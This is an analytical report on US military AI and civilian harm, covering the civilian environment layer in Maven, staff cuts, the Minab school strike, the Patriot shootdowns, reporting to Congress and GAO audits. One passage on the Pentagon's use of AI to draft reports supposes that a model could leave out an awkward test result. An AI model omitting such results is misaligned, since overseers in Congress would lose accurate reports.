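The US military has built at least two AI-related tools for protecting civilians and tried them in exercises, but nobody has published evidence that either prevented a death in combat. The office that developed them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. In February 2026, on the first day of a war in which AI helped to choose targets, missiles hit an Iranian primary school and killed at least 157 people. Press reports mostly blame old data and missed or ignored warnings rather than an AI error.

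### What became of Lewis's proposals

In 2019 Lewis proposed four ways for the Pentagon to keep its second promise, to use AI to make war safer. All four were about protecting civilians. The table shows the furthest publicly known progress on each, though classified work may have gone further.

| Proposed use | Furthest known progress |
|---|---|
| Watch a target area for changes in the risk to civilians | Lewis proposed it again in 2022; no US tool is publicly known |
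| Mine data to find the water and power supplies civilians need | The Army tried a map layer showing the civilian environment in exercises |
| Use image processing to recognise hospitals | Australian forces ran field experiments on recognising protected symbols |
| Adapt training to soldiers' mistakes | The Center ran ordinary courses and exercises, apparently without adaptive AI |

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, turned some of these ideas into alerts that a strike team could use:

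- people have entered the target area while the team was concentrating on the target;
- new images differ from those the team used to estimate civilian harm, for instance because more vehicles are parked by a building;
- the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the team was following;
- a red cross or red crescent is visible and the team has missed it.

The last alert might have saved the people in the hypothetical ambulance, if its markings were visible from above. It would give the officer a reason to look again, though it would not settle whether an attack was lawful, since fighters sometimes misuse the symbols.

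These alerts address mistakes that accurate weapons cannot prevent, such as when a crew mistakes a family for fighters and aims a precision missile at them. Lewis and Ilachinski thought existing techniques could support such tools, but they knew of no military trying to field equipment for its value in protecting civilians. CNA continued the research, and *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts more than 2,000 incidents into 12 pathways to harm that AI might help block. CNA lists CDAO and the Center among its clients for work on civilian harm, so the department probably paid for some of this research.

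### Two tools from the Civilian Protection Center

The Center's first tool adds a "civilian environment layer" to the Maven targeting system. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the Center designed the layer to support targeting, planning and intelligence. The Center sent an Army targeting specialist to two exercises to adapt the layer for use with NATO allies, and another specialist prepared a version for the headquarters of the regional commands.

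The layer is more like a good map than an AI that recognises hospitals. It could still be very useful, because a planner can see a clinic on the same screen as a target without searching another database. But its usefulness depends on accurate data, which somebody has to keep current.

The second tool is a prototype AI assistant that combines the Army's AskSage platform with the Center's own reference material. In an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, one headquarters staff used it to validate information about the civilian environment in 97 per cent less time. Three Army corps then asked for improved versions.

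The result is promising, but it measures only speed. The Center published no error rate, so the assistant might be confirming wrong information faster. A better trial would plant mistakes in the data, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the staff catch with and without the assistant.

A serving defence official thought the Maven tool gave civilians a "better layer of protection", according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The annual report covers the year to September 2025, so it does not show whether planners used either tool against Iran five months later.

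There is even less to report on friendly fire. Neither Lewis's four proposals nor the Center's projects include a tool for preventing it. However, the Center's job is to protect civilians, and other offices may have worked on friendly fire.

### The 2022 action plan and what the cuts left

The Center grew out of the department's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. The Pentagon wrote the plan after press investigations of mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, according to the law and policy site Just Security. In one of those strikes, in Kabul in August 2021, a drone killed ten civilians after the military mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's.

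The plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. Most had little to do with AI. The regional commands were to hire people who could assess harm and study where civilians live and work. The plan also called for "red teams", outside groups that challenge a plan, to help catch mistaken targets before a strike.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) judged that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025. The department had fully completed none by the deadline. Some of the problems began before the Trump administration. At least 14 parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee in charge did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024.

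In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing or greatly reducing the Center. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department had already cut most of the programme.

| Part of the programme | Around the start of 2025 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Center staff | About 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's civilian harm team | 10 | 1 |
| Steering committee | Seven meetings in two years | No meetings from December 2024 to at least September 2025 |
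| Database of civilian harm | Due to open in October 2025 | The Army stopped paying for it |
| Red team training | The Army employed instructors | The Army stopped paying for them |

(The department's annual report describes the loss of staff at the Center as "approximately two thirds". Its own figures make it more than three-quarters.)

Early reports that the Army had closed the Center, such as *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), were slightly overstated. Federal law requires the secretary to operate it, and the department asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal that requirement. The law has kept the office open, but it has not prevented the loss of its staff. The loss of the database also matters because the department had designed it to help the Center carry out three of its nine legal duties.

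Officials disagree about how serious this is. The Joint Staff told the DoD Inspector General that the department was still meeting its legal requirements, and the under secretary for policy saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's harm assessments until the department forced him out, told The Intercept that the Center now had almost no influence on operations. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but a serving official agreed with him.

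AI might help nine people do more work, but an assistant that answers questions about a town cannot replace a red team, because a red team's job is to argue with planners who already think they know the answer. The Center's AI work was a small but real attempt to keep the second promise. The department then cut the people needed to develop it further, correct its data and persuade commanders to use it.

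### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries have previously blamed poor safety work for accidents involving automated weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and later the Navy F/A-18 that Lewis used as an example, killing its pilot. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers rather than learning from data, so these were failures of automation, not modern AI.

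The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. In 2004 British investigators found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the wider system in 2005. Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. This suited a heavy missile attack, but over Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft also worked badly. Exercises had already exposed this fault, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

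Missing safety work was therefore a cause of the shootdowns. The military had done some of the testing, but it kept using the system after finding one of the faults. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### Drone boats off California

Two accidents with autonomous boats in 2025 were much less serious. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and that another had struck it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was unhurt.

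Reuters had video of the collision, so there is little doubt that it happened. The cause is less certain, but one person familiar with the accidents blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. Such communication can fail even when each system works on its own.

A test is the right place to discover that two boats may collide, so it would be unfair to treat the collision as proof of neglect. The capsizing is more worrying because it put a person at risk of drowning. A hazard analysis should have covered the possibility of the boat starting its engine while under tow, but without a published inquiry, outsiders can't tell whether one did.

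### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, inside Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also helped choose the weapons.

That morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and identified victims by name and family. Some other counts are higher. The deaths are well established, and US responsibility is very likely. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that military investigators had reached the preliminary conclusion by 11 March that the US was responsible. The government had not formally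 accepted that conclusion or released the investigation's findings by July, according to AP (2026).

#### How the school became a target

The building was once part of the base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. It had a painted sports field and had been on the internet for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as military, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that label without checking recent images.

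Two further reports differ on what went wrong. Sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had bypassed repeated warnings to check old intelligence, although the targeting platform displayed alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information.

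Both accounts could be true, since staff may have known that the data was old without knowing that the building was a school. But both rest largely on unnamed sources or unpublished findings. They may also remain hard to confirm, because by mid-July commanders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

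#### Whether AI was to blame

Nobody has shown that AI picked the school in Iran as a target. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attribute the strike to human error and old information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to discuss AI's role while the investigation continued.

The problem at Minab was apparently a wrong label in a database, so Maven's record at recognising objects doesn't explain the strike either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, its score fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions may be better, but even a perfect image classifier would have made no difference if nobody used it to check the label.

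AI may have contributed indirectly by speeding up targeting. If it ranked the school using the old label, it passed on a human mistake faster than people could have. Checking the targets was still possible, however. At half an hour each, comparing old and new images of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. It would be hard to find that many trained analysts on the first day of a war, but a military that had planned the campaign could have started earlier.

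#### Whether safety work was missing

If the press reports are right, missing safety work was a cause, though much of that work was routine data updates. The warnings reported by CNN are a weak safeguard by the military's own standard, which ranks a warning well below a design that removes the hazard. A stronger design would have blocked the release of a target until someone had checked a recent image.

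The cuts to the civilian harm programme may have contributed, but the evidence is circumstantial. Central Command had earlier included red team analysts and specialists on the civilian environment in its targeting process for strikes in Yemen, and they would have been well placed to question an old label. However, ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day, and planners who bypassed the platform's warnings might have bypassed these staff too.

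Lewis proposed software that compares old and new satellite images. In this case, it could have flagged the fence and the new entrances. The strike is therefore at least as good an argument for using more AI to protect civilians as for using less AI in targeting.

No one can say whether AI made the campaign as a whole safer or more dangerous for civilians. The Intercept reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, knew of only one active investigation of civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. To judge AI's effect, analysts would need to know which strikes it influenced and compare them with similar strikes planned without it.

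### Does protecting civilians make a military less effective?

Special operations forces in Afghanistan harmed fewer civilians and succeeded in more missions after changing how they chose targets. This is Lewis's main answer to the argument that checks should be skipped because they take time and delay in war can also kill people.

Protecting civilians and completing the mission are plausibly linked. A team that raids the wrong house frightens or kills a family and fails to capture the person it came for. Better identification prevents both failures. CNA (2024) lists poor understanding of the civilian environment and false assumptions among the four general causes of civilian harm, and either could also ruin a mission.

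The Afghan case is fairly weak evidence, though, because Lewis gives no figures and there was no comparison group. Intelligence, surveillance and the troops' experience may all have improved in the same years, which could have raised success and lowered casualties without any change in how units chose targets. Lewis also led much of the military's own research on civilian casualties, so he knew the operations well but was judging reforms he had helped to shape.

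There are better statistics for the related claim that harming civilians sets back a military's own campaign. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) compared civilian casualties with later insurgent attacks, district by district. It estimated that preventing an average incident caused by international forces, with two civilian casualties, would mean six fewer violent incidents in a typical Afghan district over the next six weeks. This supports the claim, but it does not measure the downsides of the precautions. One of the researchers, Radha Iyengar (now Radha Iyengar Plumb), later ran CDAO.

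Serving officials at the Joint Staff and the regional commands have made the same argument about the recent cuts. They told the DoD Inspector General that losing the civilian harm programme would increase the risk of failed strikes, and that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual work. Some of these officials were defending their own programmes, but the point about munitions is hard to dispute, since the missiles that hit the school at Minab destroyed nothing of military value.

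Lewis went too far when he called military concerns about this work unfounded at the release of CNA's 2024 study of civilian protection in large wars. Giving Patriot operators more control would protect friendly aircraft, but it could also let an enemy missile through during a heavy attack. Checks that correct a mistaken identification usually help the mission too, but checks that only add delay may not. An exercise such as Scarlet Dragon could measure this trade-off by giving some units the alerts Lewis proposed and counting the minutes they lost and the wrong targets they avoided.

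## What must the Pentagon report, and what can outsiders verify?

The Defense Department reports on military AI mainly to congressional committees, which often do not publish what they receive. The public can find out how many Responsible AI posts the department has filled and which of its auditors' recommendations it has yet to carry out, but not how often an AI system makes mistakes in use. The most useful regular source, the operational test office's annual report, covered AI in much less detail in 2026 than a year earlier.

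### What Congress receives

| Duty | Recipient and timing | Delivered? | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test report | Congress and the secretary, every year | Yes, on 13 March 2026 for fiscal 2025 | How weapons performed in tests, though the office took the reports off its website that summer |
| Notice of changes to Directive 3000.09 | Congress, within 30 days of a change | No change since 2023 is publicly known, so none may have been due | Nothing, unless someone releases the notice |
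| Notice of waivers of the directive | Congress, within 30 days of a waiver | Not publicly known | Nothing, unless someone releases the notice |
| Report on lethal autonomous weapons | The defence committees, every year through 2029 | First due on 31 December 2025; delivery unconfirmed | Possibly a good deal, if a committee publishes it |
| Replies to auditors | GAO, for as long as a recommendation stays open | Some late or missing | The status of each recommendation, with dates |

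The report on autonomous weapons could fill the largest gap in what outsiders know. DefenseScoop (2024) described officials as "tight-lipped" about which weapons have gone through the senior review, and the law requires the report to include a comprehensive list of the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* notes that the report can be unclassified, with a classified annex. But a committee could keep even an unclassified report in its files without publishing it, and the department could put the most informative parts in the annex.

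Congress has also asked for reports on narrower subjects. Mondaq's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* lists one on bringing human factors, such as an operator's workload, into the design of AI systems.

The department has begun using AI to write some of its reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees CDAO, said in June 2026 that having a model draft a yearly report to Congress from the underlying papers could cut the time it takes from 200 staff hours to five, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). This may be sensible if someone checks the draft carefully, but the model could leave out an awkward test result, and a committee without the papers would have no way of noticing.

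### AI in the annual test reports

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports well and frankly on the department's own weapons in general. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it judged only four of 11 systems (36 per cent) fully effective in operational tests, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years, though 11 is a small sample. The office doesn't give separate figures for systems that contain AI.

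Its general discussion of AI has shrunk.

| Fiscal year | What the general chapters contain on testing AI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | AI-enabled and autonomous systems appear as a separate area in which ranges and staff fall short |
| 2023 | A review of existing methods, a guide to good practice and several research projects |
| 2024 | A section of about 300 words, plus news of a shared test platform, a workshop on trust and the manual on testing AI |
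| 2025 | A 27-word item on the staff skills needed to test AI, and another on simulated ranges for autonomous systems |

In its earlier reports, the office acknowledged its own limits. For fiscal 2023, DOT&E wrote that there was still not enough information to evaluate AI-enabled and autonomous systems adequately. In a separate report that August, the office had found that no test range was ready for realistic tests of fully autonomous or AI systems (DiNardo, 2024, *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems*).

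The 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the chapter on ranges and staff, said that testers had to find out whether a model would still work outside the conditions it was trained for, whether an enemy could deceive it, and whether it was biased or behaved unexpectedly. It also said that test agencies needed training on the AI tools they already had. Most of these concerns also apply to the vehicle-spotting program.

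The 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* mentions none of those problems. It still requests people with skills in software integration and data analysis, in almost the same words as the year before.

Some of this has fairly innocent explanations. About half of the 2024 section was about data systems, which the office still discusses under another heading. The office had finished its manual on testing AI, so it had less policy work to describe. It also dropped the whole chapter on its strategy, not just the parts about AI. Findings about AI in a particular weapon would appear in that weapon's own chapter. But the office had also lost about half its staff, and in the 2025 edition it promised to study how cuts across the testing workforce had affected expertise in emerging technology. According to GAO, by June 2026 the office was analysing its own workforce at Congress's request.

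In its latest report, the office lists a completed report to Congress on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but gives only its title. The office also plans to "reexamine and overhaul" its test policies and manuals to suit the secretary's faster way of buying weapons, so the manual on testing AI could change before the office has used it for long.

DOT&E's 2025 summary also lacks figures on test strategies for fast-track programmes, which may skip some of the usual tests. Its *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 reported that the office had received strategies for 45 of 97 such programmes and approved 37 of them.

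### How auditors follow up

GAO publishes a web page for each audit, with the department's response to every recommendation and dated notes on what has happened since. GAO cannot make the department act, but it can send reminder letters to the department's leaders and copy them to Congress, where members can hold hearings or restrict funds, as Legis1 explains. Its latest letter to the department listed 53 unfinished recommendations across all subjects.

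| GAO audit | Recommendations | Closed | Open | Latest news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategies and inventory (2022) | 7 | 6 | 1 | In August 2026 officials expected to finish by April 2027 |
| AI workforce (2023) | 3 | 0 | 3, one partly done | GAO had heard nothing new by September 2025 |
| Responsible AI (October 2026) | 2 | 0 | 2 | The department had done neither by 22 October |

At least six of these 12 recommendations were therefore still open at the last report. The total is probably higher, because GAO also told the department in April 2026 to collect lessons from its AI purchases. According to FEDweek, an earlier GAO audit found that the department had no guidance for its components on buying AI and no timetable for writing any.

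The dated notes make delays easy to see. In September 2024, officials told GAO that a directive on who does what in AI would follow CDAO's charter. The directive had not appeared by August 2025, when the department also ordered changes to the charter. If officials meet their new target date, they will have taken five years to act on a recommendation they accepted.

GAO had defensible reasons for closing two of its AI recommendations, but neither closure shows that any AI system became safer. In the first, GAO asked for guidance that included performance indicators for AI. It closed the recommendation after the department said in its 2023 strategy that it would establish the indicators and described a process for choosing measures. The public still doesn't know what the indicators are or how the department has scored. In the second, GAO asked for a plan to bring users onto a shared platform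 for building AI. The department abandoned the platform and told GAO it had found alternatives, and GAO counted that recommendation as implemented too.

### An exemption wider than secrecy requires

Most federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, but the Defense Department is exempt, according to GAO. The 11 other agencies in GAO's 2025 study listed 1,110 uses in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. A reader can look up what each use is for and whether the agency has finished building it. For the Pentagon, the public has a total of 378 uses, which officials gave to auditors.

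Since April 2025 other agencies have also had to identify "high-impact" uses, such as those that affect people's access to benefits. They must assess the likely effects before deploying such a system, and publish a summary of any waiver from the safeguards. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own rules without publishing anything.

The exemption seems broader than it needs to be. The 2020 presidential order that created the inventories covered only uses that were neither classified nor sensitive, so a Pentagon list on the same terms would leave out secret weapons anyway. That list might include software that schedules hospital appointments or predicts when a truck will need new brakes. The best argument for a complete exemption is that many harmless entries could together reveal something sensitive, such as which bases were receiving new equipment. The department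 could address that by omitting locations.

Classification also affects the auditors' work. GAO's 2022 audit is the public version of a report it issued a month earlier, and it omits information that the department considered sensitive. Readers can't tell whether the omitted passages were about weaknesses in AI or something mundane.

Some information is missing because the department doesn't have it. Officials told GAO that protecting the government's data and intellectual property rights was one of the main difficulties in buying AI. Testers and auditors can't check a supplier's training data without a right to see it. Even when the department has the data, the supplier may treat it as a trade secret. Better contracts could secure access to the data, and could partly solve the secrecy problem by allowing the department to publish test results without the data behind them.

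### Aircraft accidents and AI mistakes

Military aviation has a much better system for learning from failure. The armed services classify accidents by the harm they do, with Class A for deaths, destroyed aircraft and the most expensive damage. Their safety centres have long published yearly counts and rates per 100,000 flying hours, so outsiders can see whether a type of aircraft is becoming more dangerous.

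After a serious crash, the Air Force usually holds two inquiries. Safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality, because a mechanic who fears punishment may not admit a mistake. A separate board collects evidence that the service can release, and its report normally becomes public with secret details removed. Holding two inquiries allows for both candour and accountability, though families and journalists sometimes complain about what the public report leaves out.

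Military AI has no equivalent public system for recording failures. In their draft defence bills for fiscal 2027, both armed services committees propose ways to record AI failures, which suggests that neither thinks the present arrangements are good enough.

At present, an AI failure may be recorded as something else or not at all. A drone that crashes because of faulty AI would probably count as an aviation accident, with no sign in the published totals that AI was the cause. If the vehicle-spotting program led an officer to fire on an ambulance, the drone would not have crashed, so the case would go to whoever investigates civilian casualties. If the officer noticed the ambulance's red crescent in time, there might be no record. A record of this last case would be the most useful to engineers, because they could fix the fault before it killed anyone.

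Copying the aviation system would not be simple, because crashes are obvious but a unit may never learn that it mistook an ambulance for a troop carrier. User reports would therefore miss many errors, and the count might rise just because a unit started looking for them. To get a meaningful error rate, analysts would have to take a random sample of the program's past decisions, check each one against other evidence, and divide the mistakes by the number checked. This is more work than counting wrecks, but software can make part of it easier by saving every image and label automatically.

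### The case for secrecy

The military has good reasons not to publish everything. If an enemy knew that a targeting program failed in heavy snow, it could move its vehicles when it snowed. The Pentagon came close to revealing this kind of weakness when it published Maven's accuracy in bad conditions. An enemy could also learn from testers' descriptions of faults or from a list of the pictures missing from a training set. Publishing failures may also make suppliers less willing to sell to the military and soldiers less willing to report problems.

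These arguments apply to details about how a system fails. They are much weaker for totals.

| Fact | Value to an enemy | Has anyone published something similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI posts filled | Almost none | Yes, GAO reported three out of ten |
| Senior reviews held and waivers granted | Low, unless the number is very small | Yes, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had needed a review |
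| AI systems tested, and how many did badly | Low, if the systems are not named | Yes, the test office does this for weapons in general |
| AI incidents by severity | Low, if published as yearly totals | Yes, the services do this for aviation |
| Error rates in particular conditions | High | Yes, for Maven |

Of the first four, reviews are the hardest to disclose safely. If the total went from zero to one, a foreign intelligence service would learn that the United States had a new autonomous weapon and might start looking for it. The department could reduce this risk by publishing a single total for several years, after a delay. Disclosing posts and tests would probably cause no harm beyond embarrassment. The test office already publishes the number of test plans it approves each year (87 in fiscal 2025), and it could say how many were for systems that contain AI.

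The department would supply all these totals itself, so someone independent would need to check them. GAO's auditors could do this because they already work with classified and sensitive information. They could pick a few AI systems at random, read the test records and incident logs, and report publicly whether the totals were accurate, without naming the systems or describing their faults.

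## Why would ethics get more attention than safety engineering?

Ethics got more attention mainly because it was easier than safety engineering and because the Pentagon's critics were asking for it. A panel could write principles in 15 months, and the department needed some to reassure technology companies after a protest at Google in 2018. Safety engineering needed specialists, test data and methods, some of which did not exist. Since 2025 the department has prioritized speed over both, so ethics was probably never the main obstacle to safety work.

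### One word for every worry

Lewis thinks that "ethics" became a catch-all for concerns about military AI, and that the department therefore turned to ethicists rather than to the people who can stop a program from failing to recognize an ambulance. If he is right, safety problems would appear in discussions labelled as ethics, and technical people would have little say in the answers.

In 2018 Brendan McCord, a Pentagon machine-learning official, said the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would consider "ethics, humanitarian considerations, long-term and short-term AI safety". MeriTalk's headline for its report, *Ethical Concerns Now in Equation for DoD's Use of AI*, mentions ethics but not safety.

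For *Toward a Balanced Approach*, Seraphin and Miles interviewed 12 experts on AI and autonomy, some of whom had helped draft standards such as the AI Ethical Principles. The experts complained that policy and military voices often overwhelm technical ones, and that people argue about autonomous weapons in the abstract instead of discussing realistic missions. The sample is small, and both researchers work for an institute of the National Defense Industrial Association, an industry group.

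Seraphin and Miles also give an example from biology of how a vague term can do damage. In 2014 the US government paused funding for new "gain-of-function" research, which alters a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Scientists had no agreed definition of the term, and the pause stopped some work on seasonal flu vaccines that officials had not meant to include. After public meetings with scientists, the government narrowed its oversight to the small share of experiments that carried serious risks.

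The Defense Innovation Board's work does not fit Lewis's theory well. The Board consulted technical experts, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as well as human rights lawyers and arms control campaigners. Although its task was to advise on ethics, at least half of the 12 recommendations in its *AI Principles* concern safety engineering. The Board asked for better test methods, benchmarks for reliability, a way to sort AI uses by risk, research into making results reproducible, and a university research project and yearly conference on AI safety.

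### Principles are quick to write

Later events support a simpler explanation, that organisations do the easiest things first. Molloy implied this in 2021 by complaining that the principles included no controls for project managers to apply. If this explanation is right, we would expect the department to have carried out the easy parts of the Board's advice well before the hard ones.

Ethics did get more attention than safety engineering. The Defense Innovation Board published its advice on 31 October 2019, and the secretary of defense adopted its five principles within four months. The department's manual on testing AI took about five years, and CNAS was still asking for testable benchmarks in 2025.

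Showing that a system meets a standard can take vastly more work than stating the standard. According to Public Citizen's *A.I. Joe*, Craig Martell, then the head of CDAO, said in 2023 that a chatbot advising staff on how to use a new battlefield technology had better be right 99.999 per cent of the time. Martell could say this in a few seconds of a television interview, but testers would need about 300,000 consecutive correct answers to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chatbot met the standard. At five minutes per answer, checking them would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of work.

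Cost explains why the ethics commitments came before the safety work better than it explains why the safety work was delayed so long. The Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in a single year, enough to pay for those 12 years of checking many times over. It had too few qualified people and too few leaders who treated the work as urgent.

### From principle to contract

Other organisations also struggle to apply the principles they adopt. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) argues that AI principles are hard to put into practice because they vary so much and depend on context. It proposes "EthicsOps", in which a team plans, carries out and monitors its ethical commitments throughout a project. The paper covers AI in general, though, and unlike the military, a hospital or a bank does not have an enemy trying to make its software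 fail.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) suggests a more specific reason, which is that the initiatives behind states' commitments on responsible AI may have no institutional connection with the people who buy weapons. For example, a diplomat can sign a declaration in favour of reliable AI without ever meeting the official who writes the contract for software that spots vehicles. The paper examines how militaries are speeding up their purchases of AI, with case studies from Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states carry their commitments into these faster processes.

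Goussac and Boulanin advise turning principles into testable requirements before asking companies for bids, because requirements are harder to add later. GAO's survey suggests that the Pentagon often fails to do this. Goussac and Boulanin relied on documents, interviews and a closed workshop, so they can describe the problem but not measure how common it is.

### The protest at Google and the UN talks

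Outside pressure best explains the timing. In spring 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven. Some resigned, and Google announced it would not renew the contract.

Klare (2019) writes in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Board for principles after this revolt. The department knew it would need Silicon Valley's engineers and feared that more of them would refuse to help. Klare also sees the principles as a response to the campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

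If critics set the agenda, the department should have answered them in public and on their own terms, then lost interest once it no longer needed their approval. The first part fits well. Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) reports that the Board began its consultation with a public session at Harvard, partly to win over sceptical academics. The second part also fits, because in 2026 the department broke with Anthropic rather than accept two limits on the use of the company's model.

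Josh Marcuse, the Board's executive director, gave Defense One a different account. He said the request for principles came from inside the department, in particular from Dana Deasy, its chief information officer. Both accounts could be true, because an official who needed Google's engineers had a good internal reason to want principles. Marcuse also had a motive to stress the internal demand, because doing so made the project look more sincere.

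Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Lewis reports that fairness and bias were the greatest international concern about AI at the 2019 talks. Many campaigners want a ban on moral grounds, which gives them little reason to ask for better testing. Public Citizen, for example, objects to the "immorality" of letting machines decide whom to kill, and thinks it would be foolish to expect Pentagon tests to prevent AI mistakes.

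But critics also raised engineering problems. The Arms Control Association, which publishes Klare's articles, told the Board that weapons should switch themselves off if they lose contact with their operators. Klare traces the principles on traceability and reliability to scientists who feared that AI would behave erratically. Some Board members also thought the draft text on switching off a misbehaving system did not do enough to ensure shutdown, so the Board amended it to cover both human and automatic shutdown.

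The anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", according to The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war*. One aim was clearly to reassure critics. But the department did more than it needed to for publicity. It later wrote the principles into its directive on autonomous weapons and paid for testing tools to support them.

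### Methods that do not exist yet

Engineers may have done less about AI safety because they did not know how. The experts interviewed by Seraphin and Miles lean towards this view. They said that autonomous systems are too complex for developers to guarantee how one will behave in extreme situations, and that there is no way to inspect a deployed system for compliance with policy. AI also usually arrives through a series of software upgrades, so reviewers may never receive a finished "AI weapon" to examine.

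The best object-detection models that can run on board a drone perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Testers who tried the vehicle-spotting program on a powerful computer might therefore not learn much about how well it would find ambulances from the air.

Missing methods explain part of the lag in safety work, but they do not appear to be the main cause. The department's manual on testing AI leaves out generative models because the methods are missing. However, the department has also neglected work that needs no scientific advance, such as holding meetings of the Responsible AI council or looking at a recent picture of the school at Minab. Immature methods are also a reason to spend more on research and tools, yet the Responsible AI budget line is now empty.

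### What managers get credit for

Programme managers may also skip safety work because they get credit for delivering a system but not for finding its faults. If the pressure that Nagy and Sivapragasam described is common, we would expect managers to rush systems into service and treat tests as obstacles. Test officials' suspicions about fast-track programmes fit this.

However, the US military is not usually in a hurry. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, points out that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Paul Scharre of CNAS says AI is held back by bureaucracy, slow acquisition and military cultures that resist change, and calls it a "fallacy" to blame ethics policies.

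Both writers want faster adoption, so they have no obvious reason to play down ethics as an obstacle. If they are right, the Pentagon will gain little speed by scrapping ethics rules. Their account also suggests a better version of the argument about incentives. Superiors probably reward managers for getting through each approval on schedule, which is not the same as delivering quickly or delivering something safe. Researchers could test this by tracking the promotions of managers who delayed a system because of a fault.

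Steckler wants the Pentagon to reward candour and encourage its staff to take more risks. These proposals work together only if somebody has measured those risks. Steckler would modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them, because soldiers won't make much use of AI they don't trust.

Scharre writes that the military lost trust in the Patriot after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 and effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. In that case, poor safety work rather than ethics rules kept a weapon out of use.

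### Safety under older names

The imbalance may be smaller than it looks, because the department does much of its safety work without calling it AI safety. It has weapon safety boards, a system safety standard and an operational test office, but a count of its AI safety offices would come to zero.

The Defense Innovation Board made a similar point in 2019. It wrote that the Navy's nuclear-powered ships had travelled more than 162 million miles in over five decades without a reactor accident that harmed people or marine life.

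This fairly counters any claim that the Pentagon doesn't care about safety, but it is less reassuring about AI. Reactor engineers understand the physics of their machines, and a reactor's behavior doesn't change overnight the way an AI model's can when it is retrained. The older offices give the department a good base of skills and habits, but its own safety specialists have said that their guidance falls short on machine learning.

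### Both have lost ground since 2025

Lewis's contrast between ethics and safety is also dated. The 2026 AI strategy leaves out the AI Ethical Principles. CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, describes its job as putting tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale", according to a notice in Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

The language of safety engineering has done a little better, since it remains in NSPM-11. But cuts to the operational test office have hurt actual safety work too.

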